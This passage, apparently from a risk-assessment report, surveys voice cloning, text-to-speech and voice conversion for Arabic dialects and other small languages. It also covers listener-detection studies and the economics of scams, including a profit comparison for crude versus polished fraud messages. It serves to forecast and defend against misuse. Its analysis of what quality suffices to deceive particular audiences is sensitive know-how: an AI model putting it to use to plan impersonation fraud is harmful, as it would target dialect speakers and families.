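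The likely explanation is that most of what a speech model has to learn isn't specific to any language. It must produce a clear human voice, match a string of letters to a stretch of sound, copy a speaker and pause in sensible places. Chinese and English recordings can teach all of this, and the Saudi recordings can then teach the Arabic. Text models also transfer general skills between unrelated languages, but grammar and vocabulary make up much more of their task, because a speech model reads out words that a person or another model has already chosen.

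The experiment doesn't show that a close relative is useless. The Chinese and English recordings outnumbered the MSA ones by about a hundred to one, but MSA removed roughly three and a half times as much error per hour, even though it came second, when most of the easy errors had gone. Chen and colleagues did not train a Saudi model on MSA without Chinese and English, so we don't know how much of the same error MSA could have removed alone.

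The Saudi collection had about 416 hours of recordings, five times the Moroccan total and a hundred times the Sudanese one, although more than half of it has no dialect label. With so much local speech, Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) could add little. It might help much more with Sudanese, which had only four hours, but nobody repeated the experiment on that dialect.

A version of the test with all the dialects together gave a similar result. The average WER was 20.9% without a separate MSA stage and 19.5% with one. Without that stage but with twice as much dialect training, it was 20.4%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the order of the data matters more than the amount of training, but the evidence for this is thin. With recognisers specialised in each dialect, the difference between the model with the MSA stage and the one with extra dialect training almost disappears (17.3% against 17.2%).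 The mixed data also included the MSA recordings, so the comparison tested only when to train on MSA, not whether to.

### What other dialects add to Moroccan

Moroccan is a better test of scarcity, because the specialised model started with only 34 hours of recordings. Chen and colleagues tried to improve it by adding more Moroccan recordings and, separately, by training on the original 34 hours together with all the other varieties. Speaker similarity in the table is an automatic score of how closely the cloned voice matches the sample, where 1 is a perfect match.

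| Training data | WER, general recogniser | WER, Moroccan recogniser | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 hours of Moroccan | 46.4% | 41.9% | 0.61 |
| 73 hours of Moroccan | 44.6% | 41.6% | 0.67 |
| 34 hours of Moroccan plus all other varieties | 40.1% | 42.6% | 0.71 |

More than doubling the Moroccan recordings had little effect on how well either recogniser could transcribe the model's speech. Adding the other varieties improved the model's voice cloning and made its speech easier for the general recogniser to transcribe, but slightly harder for the Moroccan one. The speech had perhaps become clearer but a little less Moroccan. Native speakers' ratings weakly support this, with the specialised model scoring 3.52 for dialect accuracy and a later unified model 3.46.

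When Chen and colleagues gave the unified model a Moroccan text without a region label, the general recogniser got 36.1% of the words in the resulting speech wrong and the Moroccan recogniser got 43.8% wrong. With the Moroccan label, the general recogniser's error rate rose to 40.1% and the Moroccan recogniser's fell to 42.6%. The simplest explanation is that the label made the speech more Moroccan and therefore harder for the general recogniser to transcribe.

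Training for longer did not make up for the shortage of recordings. Between 100,000 and 200,000 training steps, the Moroccan model's speaker similarity fell from 0.61 to 0.46, and its errors increased on both speech recognisers. It was probably overfitting to a small, noisy dataset and losing the general voice-cloning ability it had learned from Chinese and English. Adding noisier recordings did not help either. When Chen and colleagues used them to expand the Egyptian data from 37 to 103 hours, the word error rate rose slightly, from 18.1% to 18.3%.

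### How native speakers rated the speech

Chen and colleagues compared Habibi's unified model with Eleven v3 (alpha), an early version of a commercial model from ElevenLabs. Native speakers rated both from 1 to 5. The table lists Habibi's score first in each pair.

| Variety | Hours in Habibi's training | Dialect accuracy | Similarity to the speaker | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 921.5 | 4.24 / 4.12 | 4.19 / 3.53 | 4.04 / 4.20 |
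| Saudi | 249.3 | 3.58 / 3.70 | 3.70 / 3.16 | 3.51 / 3.45 |
| Emirati | 112.4 | 4.06 / 4.01 | 4.01 / 3.60 | 3.72 / 3.89 |
| Moroccan | 81.7 | 3.46 / 3.41 | 3.92 / 3.23 | 3.33 / 3.45 |
| Algerian | 72.9 | 3.90 / 3.79 | 4.10 / 2.48 | 3.82 / 3.76 |
| Iraqi | 70.7 | 4.21 / 3.97 | 3.82 / 3.38 | 4.18 / 3.94 |
| Egyptian | 62.2 | 3.92 / 4.21 | 4.00 / 3.79 | 3.68 / 3.99 |
| Omani | 20.7 | – | – | – |
| Tunisian | 19.4 | – | – | – |
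| Libyan | 14.8 | – | – | – |
| Levantine | 8.3 | – | – | – |
| Sudanese | 4.2 | – | – | – |

Habibi, a free model from a university group, had roughly caught up with a leading commercial model from ElevenLabs. The ElevenLabs model sounded more natural in four of the seven Arabic varieties, but in three of those (Modern Standard Arabic, Egyptian and Moroccan) it had the advantage of using voices that the company had fine-tuned it on with more than half an hour of recordings, while Habibi had only a short sample.

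The widest gap was in similarity to the speaker, where Habibi scored higher every time. Chen and colleagues suspect that ElevenLabs's model favours pleasant speech over a faithful copy. That is a reasonable choice for ordinary narration, but impersonation requires a close likeness. The comparison used only one voice for each variety except Saudi, which had three, so the scores may partly reflect how easy those voices were to clone.

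Recording quality fits the dialects' accuracy ranking better than the amount of data or distance from MSA, neither of which explains it. Saudi had the most recordings and is close to MSA, yet its accuracy rating was the second lowest. Algerian, a Maghrebi dialect like Moroccan, scored well above Saudi. The real Saudi and Moroccan recordings in the test set, which came from the same sources as much of the training data, had the lowest automatic naturalness scores of the six dialects. Across the six, this score correlates at about 0.89 with Habibi's dialect accuracy, compared with −0.45 for hours of data.

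Six dialects are too few to settle the matter. ElevenLabs's model also scored lowest for dialect accuracy on Moroccan and Saudi, though it was presumably trained on different recordings. Strict raters, awkward test sentences or the dialects themselves could have lowered both models' scores. "Saudi", for instance, covers at least the speech of Najd, the Hijaz and the Gulf coast, and a listener from one region may give a low score to an accent from another.

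### When the recogniser is a poor judge

The last five dialects in the table have no ratings because Chen and colleagues trained on them but left them out of their benchmark. Habibi accepts Sudanese and Libyan labels, but that doesn't show it produces good speech in either dialect. An automatic test based on speech recognition might not have helped much, because even the recogniser made for Moroccan got 55% of the words wrong in real Moroccan speech, about as many as the general one.

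*X-Voice* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a clearer test of how misleading recognisers can be, because its listeners also rated real recordings. The X-Voice model, which also builds on F5-TTS, clones voices in 30 languages. These include Maltese but no variety of Arabic in the usual sense. Ten native speakers of each language rated the speech for intelligibility, a score that also covered pronunciation and natural rhythm.

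| Language | WER, real speech | WER, X-Voice | Listeners' rating, real speech | Listeners' rating, X-Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 76.1% | 68.1% | 4.38 | 4.08 |
| Bulgarian | 12.6% | 9.8% | 4.55 | 2.78 |

The recogniser transcribed Maltese very poorly, whether the speech was real or synthetic, yet Maltese listeners rated the synthetic speech nearly as highly as the real speech. In Bulgarian, the recogniser made fewer mistakes with the synthetic speech than with the real speech, but listeners rated the synthetic speech much lower. A forecaster who relied on word error rate would have underestimated the quality of the Maltese synthetic speech and overestimated that of the Bulgarian. These ratings also don't measure whether speech rated 4 would deceive anyone.

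### Cloning a voice without a transcript

Habibi needs a transcript of the voice sample as well as the sample itself, which can be an obstacle in a dialect with no agreed spelling. Xu and colleagues removed this obstacle with X-Voice. They used an early version of X-Voice to generate about 10,500 hours of speech in the voices of real speakers. They then trained the final version to reproduce the real recordings, using the synthetic speech as the voice sample and leaving out its transcript so that the model had to learn the speaker's voice from sound alone.

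X-Voice does not need a transcript of the victim's voice sample, so the sample can be in a language that nobody writes. The user still has to supply text in one of its 30 languages for it to speak. It could make a Moroccan appear to speak French or Maltese, but not Darija. Training a model to speak a dialect still requires transcribed recordings of that dialect, and far more of them than a single voice sample.

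Cloning a voice without a transcript also has a drawback that matters more for dialects than for standard languages. The model reproduces a person's pronunciation less well, especially if they have an accent, and its speech drifts towards the standard. Xu and colleagues give this as the reason listeners often found the final version less like the speaker. For example, the clone of someone from a small town might match their pitch and tone but have a newsreader's accent.

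### Distant languages and very small collections

Tibetan has no close relative among the languages with plenty of speech data, and it shares little vocabulary with Chinese, a distant relative. In *Tibetan-TTS*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted a model that China Telecom had pretrained on about 200,000 hours of Chinese and English and 5,000 hours of speech in various dialects. Tibetan spelling reflects an older pronunciation and often differs greatly from modern speech, so they replaced the model's text tokens with ones suited to Tibetan. One version used whole syllables as tokens, and the other used fragments chosen by how often they occur in Tibetan text.

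Ten native speakers rated the version with fragments 4.35, the version with syllables 4.28, and a commercial Tibetan voice 3.74. The syllable version pronounced 97.6% of syllables correctly, the fragment version 96.6%, and the commercial voice 93.8%.

Those ratings are about a point above Habibi's naturalness score for Moroccan Arabic. The scores come from different panels and can't be compared directly, and He and colleagues do not say how many hours of Tibetan they used. Still, the result is hard to explain if closeness to a well-documented language sets the limit on quality. The team had help from a university in Lhasa and checked recordings against their transcripts by hand, which may have mattered more. They have so far covered only Ü-Tsang, the dialect group of central Tibet. Amdo, which has no tones and has complex consonant clusters, would need more work.

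When a language has very few speakers, a synthetic voice raises the worry that everyone will know whose it is. Wang, Pine and Geng (2026), in *Exploring Cross-Lingual Voice Conversion Methods for Anonymizing Low-Resource Text-to-Speech*, built voices that do not identify the people who made the recordings, for two Indigenous languages of Canada, nêhiyawêwin (Plains Cree) and SENĆOŦEN. Of the methods they compared, training on English alongside the Indigenous language gave the most consistent results across the two languages. The English data gave the model other voices to use, even though English is unrelated to either language. *Supporting SENCOTEN Language Documentation Efforts with Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) found a similar benefit in speech recognition, where systems that started from large pretrained models clearly outperformed conventional ones, particularly on words missing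 from the SENĆOŦEN training data.

Adapting a speech model to a new language can require very few resources. In *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Low-Resource Text-to-Speech*, Kwon, So and Lee (2025) taught a pretrained model a new language using recordings of one speaker and a single graphics processor. They did this by training added parameters equal to 1.72% of the model's parameters.

### One model for 646 languages

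Developers can also add many small languages at once. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVoice*, describe an open voice-cloning model from the Chinese company Xiaomi that covers 646 languages. They combined 50 open datasets with a total of 581,000 hours, of which English supplied 206,000 and Algerian Arabic fewer than 10. To stop the large languages from drowning out the small ones, they repeated each language's recordings according to this formula:

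r = (D_max ÷ D)^(1 − β), rounded to a whole number and never less than 1

D is the number of hours in the language, D_max is the number in the largest language, and β controls how much of the imbalance remains. A β of 1 leaves the imbalance unchanged, and a β of 0 gives all languages about equal training time. Zhu and colleagues chose 0.8. English has 21,376 times as many hours as Algerian, which has 9.64, so r for Algerian is 21,376 to the power of 0.2, or about 7. Training therefore repeats the Algerian recordings about seven times for each pass through the English ones. English still gets about 3,000 times as much training time as Algerian, down from about 21,000.

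Zhu and colleagues also started OmniVoice's training from the parameters of a small language model instead of random numbers. In a test with English, this reduced the word error rate from about 2.5% to 1.6%. If the same holds for dialects, a text model that has learned to write a dialect will be a better starting point for a speech model in that dialect.

OmniVoice's synthetic speech had a character error rate, the share of letters a speech recogniser gets wrong when transcribing it, of 5% or less in 82 of the 102 languages tested, including many with under 10 hours of recordings. In Māori the rate was 2.0%, compared with 4.9% for real speakers. A Māori community can therefore no longer rely on keeping its own recordings private to stop others from generating intelligible Māori speech, although the test doesn't show whether Māori listeners would accept the voice.

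OmniVoice was weaker in Hebrew. With 13 hours of training data, its error rate was 9.8%, twice that of real speech. Hebrew spelling omits most vowels, as Arabic does, and a few recordings may not be enough for a model to learn to fill them in. The error rate for Standard Arabic was only 1.9%, but Standard Arabic has far more data than any dialect. OmniVoice's training data also includes Egyptian (23 hours), Libyan (20), Chadian (2) and several other kinds of Arabic, but Zhu and colleagues tested none of them.

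### Building on someone else's release

Zhu and colleagues found some of their Moroccan, Jordanian and Emirati recordings through the paper on Habibi, which had appeared three months earlier. A release thus helps later developers even if they don't use the model, because they can find recordings through its list of sources and check their progress against its benchmark.

MenaVoice fine-tuned Habibi on Algerian conversation to make *KasbahTTS-V0*, which appeared within a year of the original. Because Habibi could already generate some Algerian Arabic, MenaVoice did not have to train a speech model from scratch. *KasbahTTS-V0* can clone a voice from a few seconds of audio, and its licence lets anyone use or modify it.

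MenaVoice says KasbahTTS sometimes repeats words and can't read numerals or handle French, which Algerians mix into everyday conversation. An Algerian voice that never uses a French word could sound odd to a relative even if its accent were perfect. MenaVoice gives sample recordings but no test results, so KasbahTTS is evidence of how easily a small group can produce a dialect model, but not of how good such a model is. Few people seem to have noticed KasbahTTS, whose page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, showed three downloads in a month.

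### Letting a person supply the dialect

Voice conversion avoids most of these difficulties. A person says the words, and the software makes them sound as if someone else said them. As *Anonymizing Speech* (2023) explains, a typical system separates what someone says from the characteristics of their voice. It then combines the content with a description of another speaker's voice to generate new audio. Early systems had to learn from recordings of both people saying the same sentences, but later ones do not.

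The human speaker supplies the dialect, the rhythm, the hesitations and the French words. The software requires no transcript or analysis of meaning, so in principle it should work equally well in every language. *Voice Conversion for Stuttered Speech, Instruments, Unseen Languages and Textually Described Voices* (2023) tested this idea with pairs of speakers whose languages were both absent from the model's training data.

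In practice, the software does need some exposure to the sounds. *EZ-Ar-VC* (Hamed, Arigala and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing systems on Arabic, with the aim of hiding speakers' identities in medical and educational recordings. One of them, EZ-VC, had worked well on European and Indian languages that were not in its training data, but its Arabic speech had a heavy foreign accent. EZ-VC represents speech as a sequence of units from a fixed inventory, which had no good match for some Arabic consonants, such as *q* and the sounds made deep in the throat.

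Hamed and colleagues therefore trained a new version on about 5,000 hours of Arabic and 1,000 hours of English and French. Most of the recordings had no transcripts. Training on such recordings is especially useful for dialects, because untranscribed speech from broadcasts and the internet is plentiful. Listeners' ratings for native-sounding pronunciation rose from 3.81 to 4.67 out of 5, and for naturalness from 3.68 to 4.53.

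Another system, kNN-VC, scored 4.62 for pronunciation without any extra Arabic training. It builds its output from the closest-sounding slices of the target speaker's recordings, so if that person speaks Arabic, the recordings already contain Arabic sounds.

The new model also worked for dialects with little training data. It scored 4.44 for pronunciation in Algerian and 4.26 in both Palestinian and Yemeni. Ratings were about as high when the two speakers came from different parts of the Arab world as when they shared a dialect. The model did only slightly worse on mixtures of Tunisian and French. For comparison, no dialect in Habibi's tests scored above 4.21 for accuracy, though those tests used different listeners and questions.

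These ratings probably overstate the model's quality. The same ten people judged every dialect, so most of them were rating mainly dialects other than their own, and they may have accepted accents that locals would not. Hamed and colleagues also wanted to disguise speakers, so they asked listeners how different the output sounded from the original speaker, not how much it sounded like the target. In an automatic comparison, the output was closer to the target (0.57) than to the original speaker (0.31), but this does not show that it would fool someone who knows the target.

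### What each method makes cheap

Unlike synthesis, voice conversion requires a person who can speak the dialect, but it lets them sound like a particular individual even where synthesis has hardly begun. For example, a convincing impersonation in Sudanese Arabic is possible without a model trained on four hours of Sudanese recordings. Conversion may be the more immediate danger for small communities, since a fraudster who grew up in one already speaks its dialect.

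But voice conversion needs a person to speak every message. A faked recording of a politician takes one performance, however many people hear it, while fraudulent calls to a thousand families would take a thousand conversations. The number of willing speakers limits how many calls can happen at once, and that limit is low in a language with only a few hundred fluent speakers.

With speech synthesis, each additional message costs almost nothing to produce. Zhu and colleagues report that OmniVoice, at its standard setting, produces ten seconds of speech in about 0.6 seconds on one graphics processor. Combined with a text model, it could let outsiders produce speech in a dialect without help from anyone who knows it. But then no speaker of the dialect would catch either model's mistakes before the listener hears them. The text model has to write natural dialect in a spelling that the speech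 model can read, and the speech model has to guess the missing vowels and use the right local sounds. If the text model slips into MSA, even the best Moroccan voice will read out MSA.

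## How good the output must be to deceive

A slip into Modern Standard Arabic would ruin an impersonation of a Moroccan's sister, but not a fake notice from a bank, because Moroccans expect banks to write formally. The quality needed to deceive therefore depends on the audience and the type of misuse. It is often well below native quality, so a forecaster who assumes that models must match native speakers will predict many misuses too late.

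| Misuse | What a Moroccan audience expects | What the output must get right |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk text messages | Formal Arabic, if from an institution | One short text |
| Long written conversation | Darija in a personal style | Hundreds of messages that fit the replies |
| Short cloned-voice call | Darija in a familiar voice | A few seconds of speech |
| Live call | Darija, often mixed with French | Speech, comprehension and timing |
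| Political audio | MSA in a speech, Darija in private | A famous voice that people can replay |

### Bulk messages

Bulk messages have the lowest threshold. The sender can throw away bad drafts and send one good text to any number of people, so a model that usually writes poorly may still be useful.

*Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (Macko, 2026) measured how often the output is usable. Sixteen open-weight models wrote 17,280 social media texts in ten languages, for or against six false stories about politics and health. Three other language models judged the texts by majority vote. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and "partly" counts as half.

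| Language | Right language | Linguistic acceptability | Content quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| German | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Slovak | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Estonian | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.47 |

About a quarter of the Slovak texts were not in Slovak, and the Estonian texts had the lowest quality. A sender who doesn't know Estonian would also struggle to pick out the good texts.

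These averages reflect the age and size of the models more than the difficulty of Slovak or Estonian. Across all ten languages, Llama 3.1 70B wrote in the right language 71% of the time, and the smallest Llama model 52%. The later Llama 3.3 70B scored 100%, as did Google's Gemma 3 27B. Refusals may explain part of the improvement, because Llama 3.1 70B refused about a third of the requests and a refusal in English would count as the wrong language. But the newer models also scored at least 0.90 for linguistic acceptability, compared with 0.49 for Llama 3.1 70B, and they are themselves well behind today's best open-weight models. The grading is another weakness, because the judges are language models, and one that knows little Estonian may not grade it reliably.

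### When a crude message helps

Some fraudsters may not want a convincing message. Herley (2012), in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, argued that a far-fetched story can be an advantage. Sending messages is cheap, but handling each reply takes time, and most people who reply never pay. A comical tale of West African riches puts off everyone except the most gullible, so those who reply are the most likely to pay. This filtering matters most when potential victims are rare. Herley calculated that if potential victims become ten times rarer, the number a fraudster can find may fall by a factor of a thousand.

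To see how the argument works and when it fails, suppose a fraudster sends a message to a million people and gains $500 from each victim.

| | Polished message | Crude message |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 50 |
| Victims among them | 20 | 10 |
| Profit if each reply costs $20 to handle | −$10,000 | $4,000 |
| Profit if each reply costs $0.50 to handle | $9,500 | $4,975 |

The crude message works better when paid staff handle the replies, because it wastes less of their time. If a model handles the replies for almost nothing, the polished message works better because it reaches twice as many victims. So as AI takes over these conversations, scammers have less reason to send crude messages.

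Herley's argument also fails when the fraudster targets a particular victim, because someone impersonating a man's brother cannot move on to a more gullible man. Bad dialect is a poor substitute for a silly story, which screens out sceptical people and leaves the credulous. Clumsy Darija would probably put off many Moroccans of both kinds, because they all know how their neighbours speak.

### Long written conversations

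In romance-baiting scams, fraudsters befriend strangers online over weeks or months and then steer them into fake investments. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into the job. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims or built their trust. These workers had the same reason as Herley's fraudster to filter out unpromising people, but they did it by asking early on about a person's job, family and investment experience.

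Gressel and colleagues then had 22 people exchange messages for a week with two partners, a human and a language model. The participants thought both were human. They trusted the model more and complied with its requests 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a long conversation does not necessarily expose a model in a language it writes well.

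A dialect is harder to keep up for a week than for a single message, because every message is another chance to slip. If each message independently has a 2% chance of containing a giveaway, the chance of at least one in a hundred messages is 87% (1 − 0.98^100). A model that can deceive someone with a single text may therefore be far too weak to sustain a fake friendship. The threshold is lower if the supposed friend claims to come from somewhere else. Moroccans, for example, understand Egyptian Arabic and would not expect an Egyptian to write Darija.

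### Short calls and live calls

In the California kidnapping fraud, the daughter's cloned voice only had to sound panicked for a moment, and a man did the rest of the talking. A short cry for help contains few words that could reveal the wrong dialect. Short clips also make the voice itself harder to judge. Barrington and colleagues found that listeners were better at telling clones from real voices when the clips were longer and when the speech was unscripted.

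Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, gave each of 4,100 American adults a recording or transcript of one fraudulent call and asked whether they would do what the caller wanted. Across the AI calls, 16.5% said yes or were unsure. The figure rose to 36.1% for a cloned voice playing a sister in distress. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* (2026), a summary of the study, gives a figure of 32.6% for a human voice asking for a donation.

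The best predictor of compliance was how persuasive people found the caller, regardless of whether they thought the voice was human. So a voice may not need to be flawless if the story is good. However, people were responding to an imagined situation, and the sister was not their own.

The team also estimated what the calls would earn. Human callers paid American wages would lose $27 an hour, while the three most profitable AI systems would make between $1 and $3. AI has less of an advantage over local swindlers where wages are much lower.

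Unlike a recording, a fully automated live call has to understand the victim, and this may be the biggest obstacle in Darija. Even the recogniser made for Moroccan Arabic got more than half the words wrong in Chen and colleagues' real recordings, which were noisy, as many phone calls are. A system that misheard half of what a victim said would soon give an answer that made no sense, however good its accent. Live calls by AI alone therefore probably have the highest threshold of the five misuses. Voice conversion lowers it, because a Moroccan can do the listening and talking.

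### Political audio

In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire got a call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the primary. According to Barrington and colleagues, the fake lasted 40 seconds. That is much longer than a cry for help, and nearly every listener knew the voice. Listeners can also replay political audio, and journalists can compare it with real speeches. In one large study that Barrington and colleagues cite, people spotted fabricated political speeches at least 80% of the time, although they did worse with sound alone than with video.

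However, a political fake can do harm without fooling most people. If it goes to 50,000 voters and 80% see through it, it still deceives 10,000. A fraudster who targets one person fails if that person sees through the fake.

In Arabic, the threshold also depends on the setting. Leaders usually give formal speeches in MSA, and Habibi got a higher accuracy rating for MSA than for Moroccan Arabic. A fake official address should therefore become feasible before a fake recording of the same politician chatting in Moroccan Arabic.

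### Sensitivity and bias

Most of these experiments ask listeners whether a voice is human or AI. Listeners' accuracy depends on how well they can hear a difference and on which answer they prefer when unsure. Signal detection theory separates these two factors, which are called sensitivity and bias.

Lavan and colleagues count a hit when a listener calls a human voice human, and a false alarm when a listener calls an AI voice human. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then:

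Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z is 0 for 50%, about 0.5 for 69%, about 1 for 84% and about −0.5 for 31%. A d′ of 0 means the listener cannot tell the voices apart. A negative c means the listener leans towards answering "human".

Suppose a listener hears 100 human and 100 AI clips in a standard language, and as many in a dialect.

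| | Human clips called human | AI clips called human | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard language | 69 | 31 | 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.0 | 0 |
| Dialect | 84 | 50 | 1.0 − 0 = 1.0 | −0.5 |

The listener is equally good at telling AI voices from human ones in the standard language and the dialect, and overall accuracy hardly changes (69% and 67%). But the listener is more inclined to judge a dialect voice human, so the AI voice deceives them 50 times in the dialect and only 31 times in the standard language. A fraudster using the dialect benefits from that bias.

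Bias can also make people look more skilled than they are. Participants in the study by Heiding and colleagues correctly identified 70.3% of AI voices but only 24.3% to 45.8% of human ones, because they tended to label voices as AI whether or not they were. Those figures give a d′ between about −0.2 and 0.4, so the listeners could barely tell AI voices from human ones.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) also tested the opening seconds of fraudulent calls and reports a d′ near zero. The 22 listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. All 16 clips came from just two people and two artificial voices, so the result may reflect those particular voices.

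### Dundonian Scots

Neil Kirk, a psychologist at Abertay University in Dundee, used this method to study dialect. For Kirk (2025), *Eh? Aye!*, he recorded men saying six phrases in Scottish Standard English and in Dundonian, the city's Scots dialect. "The dog had five puppies", for example, became "The doag had fev puppies". Kirk then used AI software to give each speaker a new voice, and listeners had to say whether each clip was human or AI.

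The first experiment had 100 listeners, most of them Scottish. They were better than chance at telling human voices from AI ones, and their sensitivity did not differ significantly between the two varieties. But they tended to answer "human", especially for the Dundonian clips. The second experiment had 100 listeners from southern and eastern England. They were worse at telling the voices apart, and their bias towards "human" was spread more evenly over the two varieties. Abertay University's *Study shows that AI can convincingly mimic regional dialects* reports that the Scottish group correctly identified 57% of genuine voices and the English group 52%, where guessing would give 50%.

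Kirk's explanation is that people do not expect technology to speak like them if it never has. Scots are used to machines not understanding them, so they assume a voice that says "doag" belongs to a person. "Why would you expect it to speak like you?" he asks in an interview with Quinn, in *Too Authentic to be Synthetic*. He calls these expectations MINDSET, for "Minority, Indigenous, Non-standard, and Dialect-Shaped Expectations of Technology".

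Familiarity could produce a similar effect. Lavan and colleagues found that British listeners were more likely to judge a voice human if it had a British accent than an American one, although synthetic voices exist in both accents. But familiarity alone does not easily explain why Kirk's Scottish listeners showed much less bias with Scottish Standard English, which is also familiar to them.

A follow-up, Kirk (2026), *Vigilance towards AI voices can be nudged through a change in 'MINDSET'*, tested the explanation more directly. In the first experiment, with 150 people, some participants read a short positive or negative notice about AI's abilities before judging the voices. The positive notice, which described how authentically AI can produce Scottish accents and dialects, significantly reduced "human" answers. A second experiment, also with 150 people, tested a warning about the dangers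 of AI deception. The warning had no measurable effect by itself and worked only when combined with the information about dialects. If reading anything about AI made listeners warier, the warning alone should have worked too. Expectations about what the technology can do therefore seem to be at least part of the cause.

According to Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud*, the notices made people more cautious but no better at telling which voices were real. Quinn writes that the notices roughly doubled the recognition of synthetic voices, but if listeners were no better at telling the voices apart, they must also have mistaken more real people for AI. Kirk accepts that a public campaign might lead some people to distrust a genuine call from their bank, but still thinks it worthwhile.

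Kirk's experiments are limited as evidence about fraud because a sentence like "The dog had five puppies" gives nobody a reason to be suspicious. The Americans who heard fraudulent calls tended to answer "AI", so listeners might also be more suspicious of a Dundonian voice asking for money. Local speech could still help the caller. Kirk suggests that a Scot may take a southern English voice for a scammer but a local one for someone from the nearby bank branch. *How scammers can persuade you with AI* (University of Cincinnati, 2026) reports that a study by Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor, also found that vocal similarity makes phone scams more persuasive.

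The experiments also do not show that a text-to-speech system can speak Dundonian well enough to deceive listeners, because Kirk's software changed a man's voice but started from his own Dundonian pronunciation.

### Local ears for false accents

People are quite good at hearing when an outsider imitates their accent. For *Evidence that cultural groups differ in their abilities to detect fake accents*, Goodman, Crema and colleagues (2024) recorded speakers of seven British and Irish accents, including those of Belfast, Glasgow and Essex. The speakers then imitated one another's accents, and the researchers picked the best attempts. Listeners heard clips of about two seconds and judged which were fake.

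Listeners were right in 62% of 12,290 answers. People who spoke the accent themselves were likely to be right 62% to 73% of the time, and others 56% to 65%. The advantage was clearest for Dublin, Glasgow and north-east England. Native listeners can do much better with longer samples. Goodman and colleagues cite Hoskin and Foulkes's work on asylum tests, in which Syrians recognised genuine Syrians about 90% to 100% of the time and other Arabic speakers correctly rejected impostors 85% to 88% of the time.

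In a follow-up, Goodman and Foley (2025) repeated the test with 2,033 people, most of them in the United States. Native listeners from Belfast, Dublin and Glasgow again did better than outsiders, but speakers of Received Pronunciation, the standard accent of England, did not. Goodman and Foley think that people in places with a history of conflict with outsiders have more reason to listen for impostors. This is speculative, since only 28 people from Belfast and 34 from Glasgow took part, but it suggests that how good a fake accent must be to convince native listeners may differ even between varieties that models reproduce equally well.

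These results can be reconciled with Kirk's finding that a local accent made Scots more trusting, because the two sets of experiments tested different kinds of fake. Goodman's impostors were people imitating an accent, so listeners could catch them by a wrong vowel. Kirk's AI clips altered the voice but started from genuine Dundonian speech, so they contained few such mistakes. Scots can therefore be expert at noticing a false accent without having any special skill at noticing an artificial voice.

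The same expertise may even explain the trust. People who know how hard their accent is to fake have good reason to believe a stranger who gets it right. Before synthetic speech, only a person could do so, and usually only one who had lived among them. When a synthetic voice is good enough, a local accent no longer shows that the speaker is local, but listeners may go on relying on it.

For a dialect, then, a small improvement near the threshold can make a large difference. Moroccans will hear the mistakes in a voice that speaks almost correct Darija, and are likely to become suspicious. If they hear no mistakes, they may be less suspicious than English speakers would be of an equally good voice in English, because English speakers have heard machines talk for years. Neither Kirk's nor Goodman's team tested Arabic, so this is a prediction.

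The extra trust may not last. Lavan and colleagues played the same 40 human recordings to two groups of listeners. The group that heard them mixed with ordinary synthetic voices judged 81% of them human, compared with only 62% for the group that heard them mixed with more realistic clones. Once people have heard convincing fakes, they begin to doubt real voices too. Speakers of a dialect may therefore be most vulnerable just after a good synthetic voice becomes available, before they have heard it in advertisements, on customer service lines or in news reports about fraud.

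## Access to models and the strength of safeguards by language

A model that writes or speaks a dialect well endangers the dialect's speakers only once people who would misuse the model can get it. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. It loses these controls if it releases the model's weights, because anyone can then run a private copy and the company cannot recall it. Access is no longer an obstacle for speech in the main Arabic dialects, since the speech model Habibi is free and about as good as a leading commercial system. The best text models are still closed, so much of the risk from text depends on how soon open-weight models catch up.

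### The open-weight delay

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. In May 2026, it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives later estimates of longer delays for particular skills, with six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

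Those figures may be too low. A 2026 forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, compares public and private benchmarks and argues that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that open models may look worse than they are because of faults at the companies hosting them. A general delay of four to eight months fits all of this evidence.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and scores 150 on Epoch AI's index. It received high grades for its Moroccan Arabic (Darija), though GPT-5 itself gave most of those grades. By April 2026, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 151.6 on the index. If Kimi K2.6 also matched GPT-5 in Darija, a model with GPT-5's level of Darija would have become free to download within about eight months. But the index does not measure skill in particular languages, and there are signs that open-weight models are further behind in smaller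 languages.

### A wider gap in low-resource languages

*African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compares models on seven tasks in English and 14 African languages. Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B and its closed Gemini 2.0 Flash had almost the same average in English, 79.5 and 79.7. In the African languages, Gemma averaged 52.6 and Gemini 66.5. The English averages were so close partly because Gemini did unusually badly at English reading comprehension. In mathematics, where it had no such problem, Gemini led by 5 points in English and 20 in the African languages.

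The gap also widens within India. *IndicIFEval* (Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models followed instructions that a program can check, such as including a given word or writing a set number of paragraphs. The table shows the best score in each group for five of the 15 languages.

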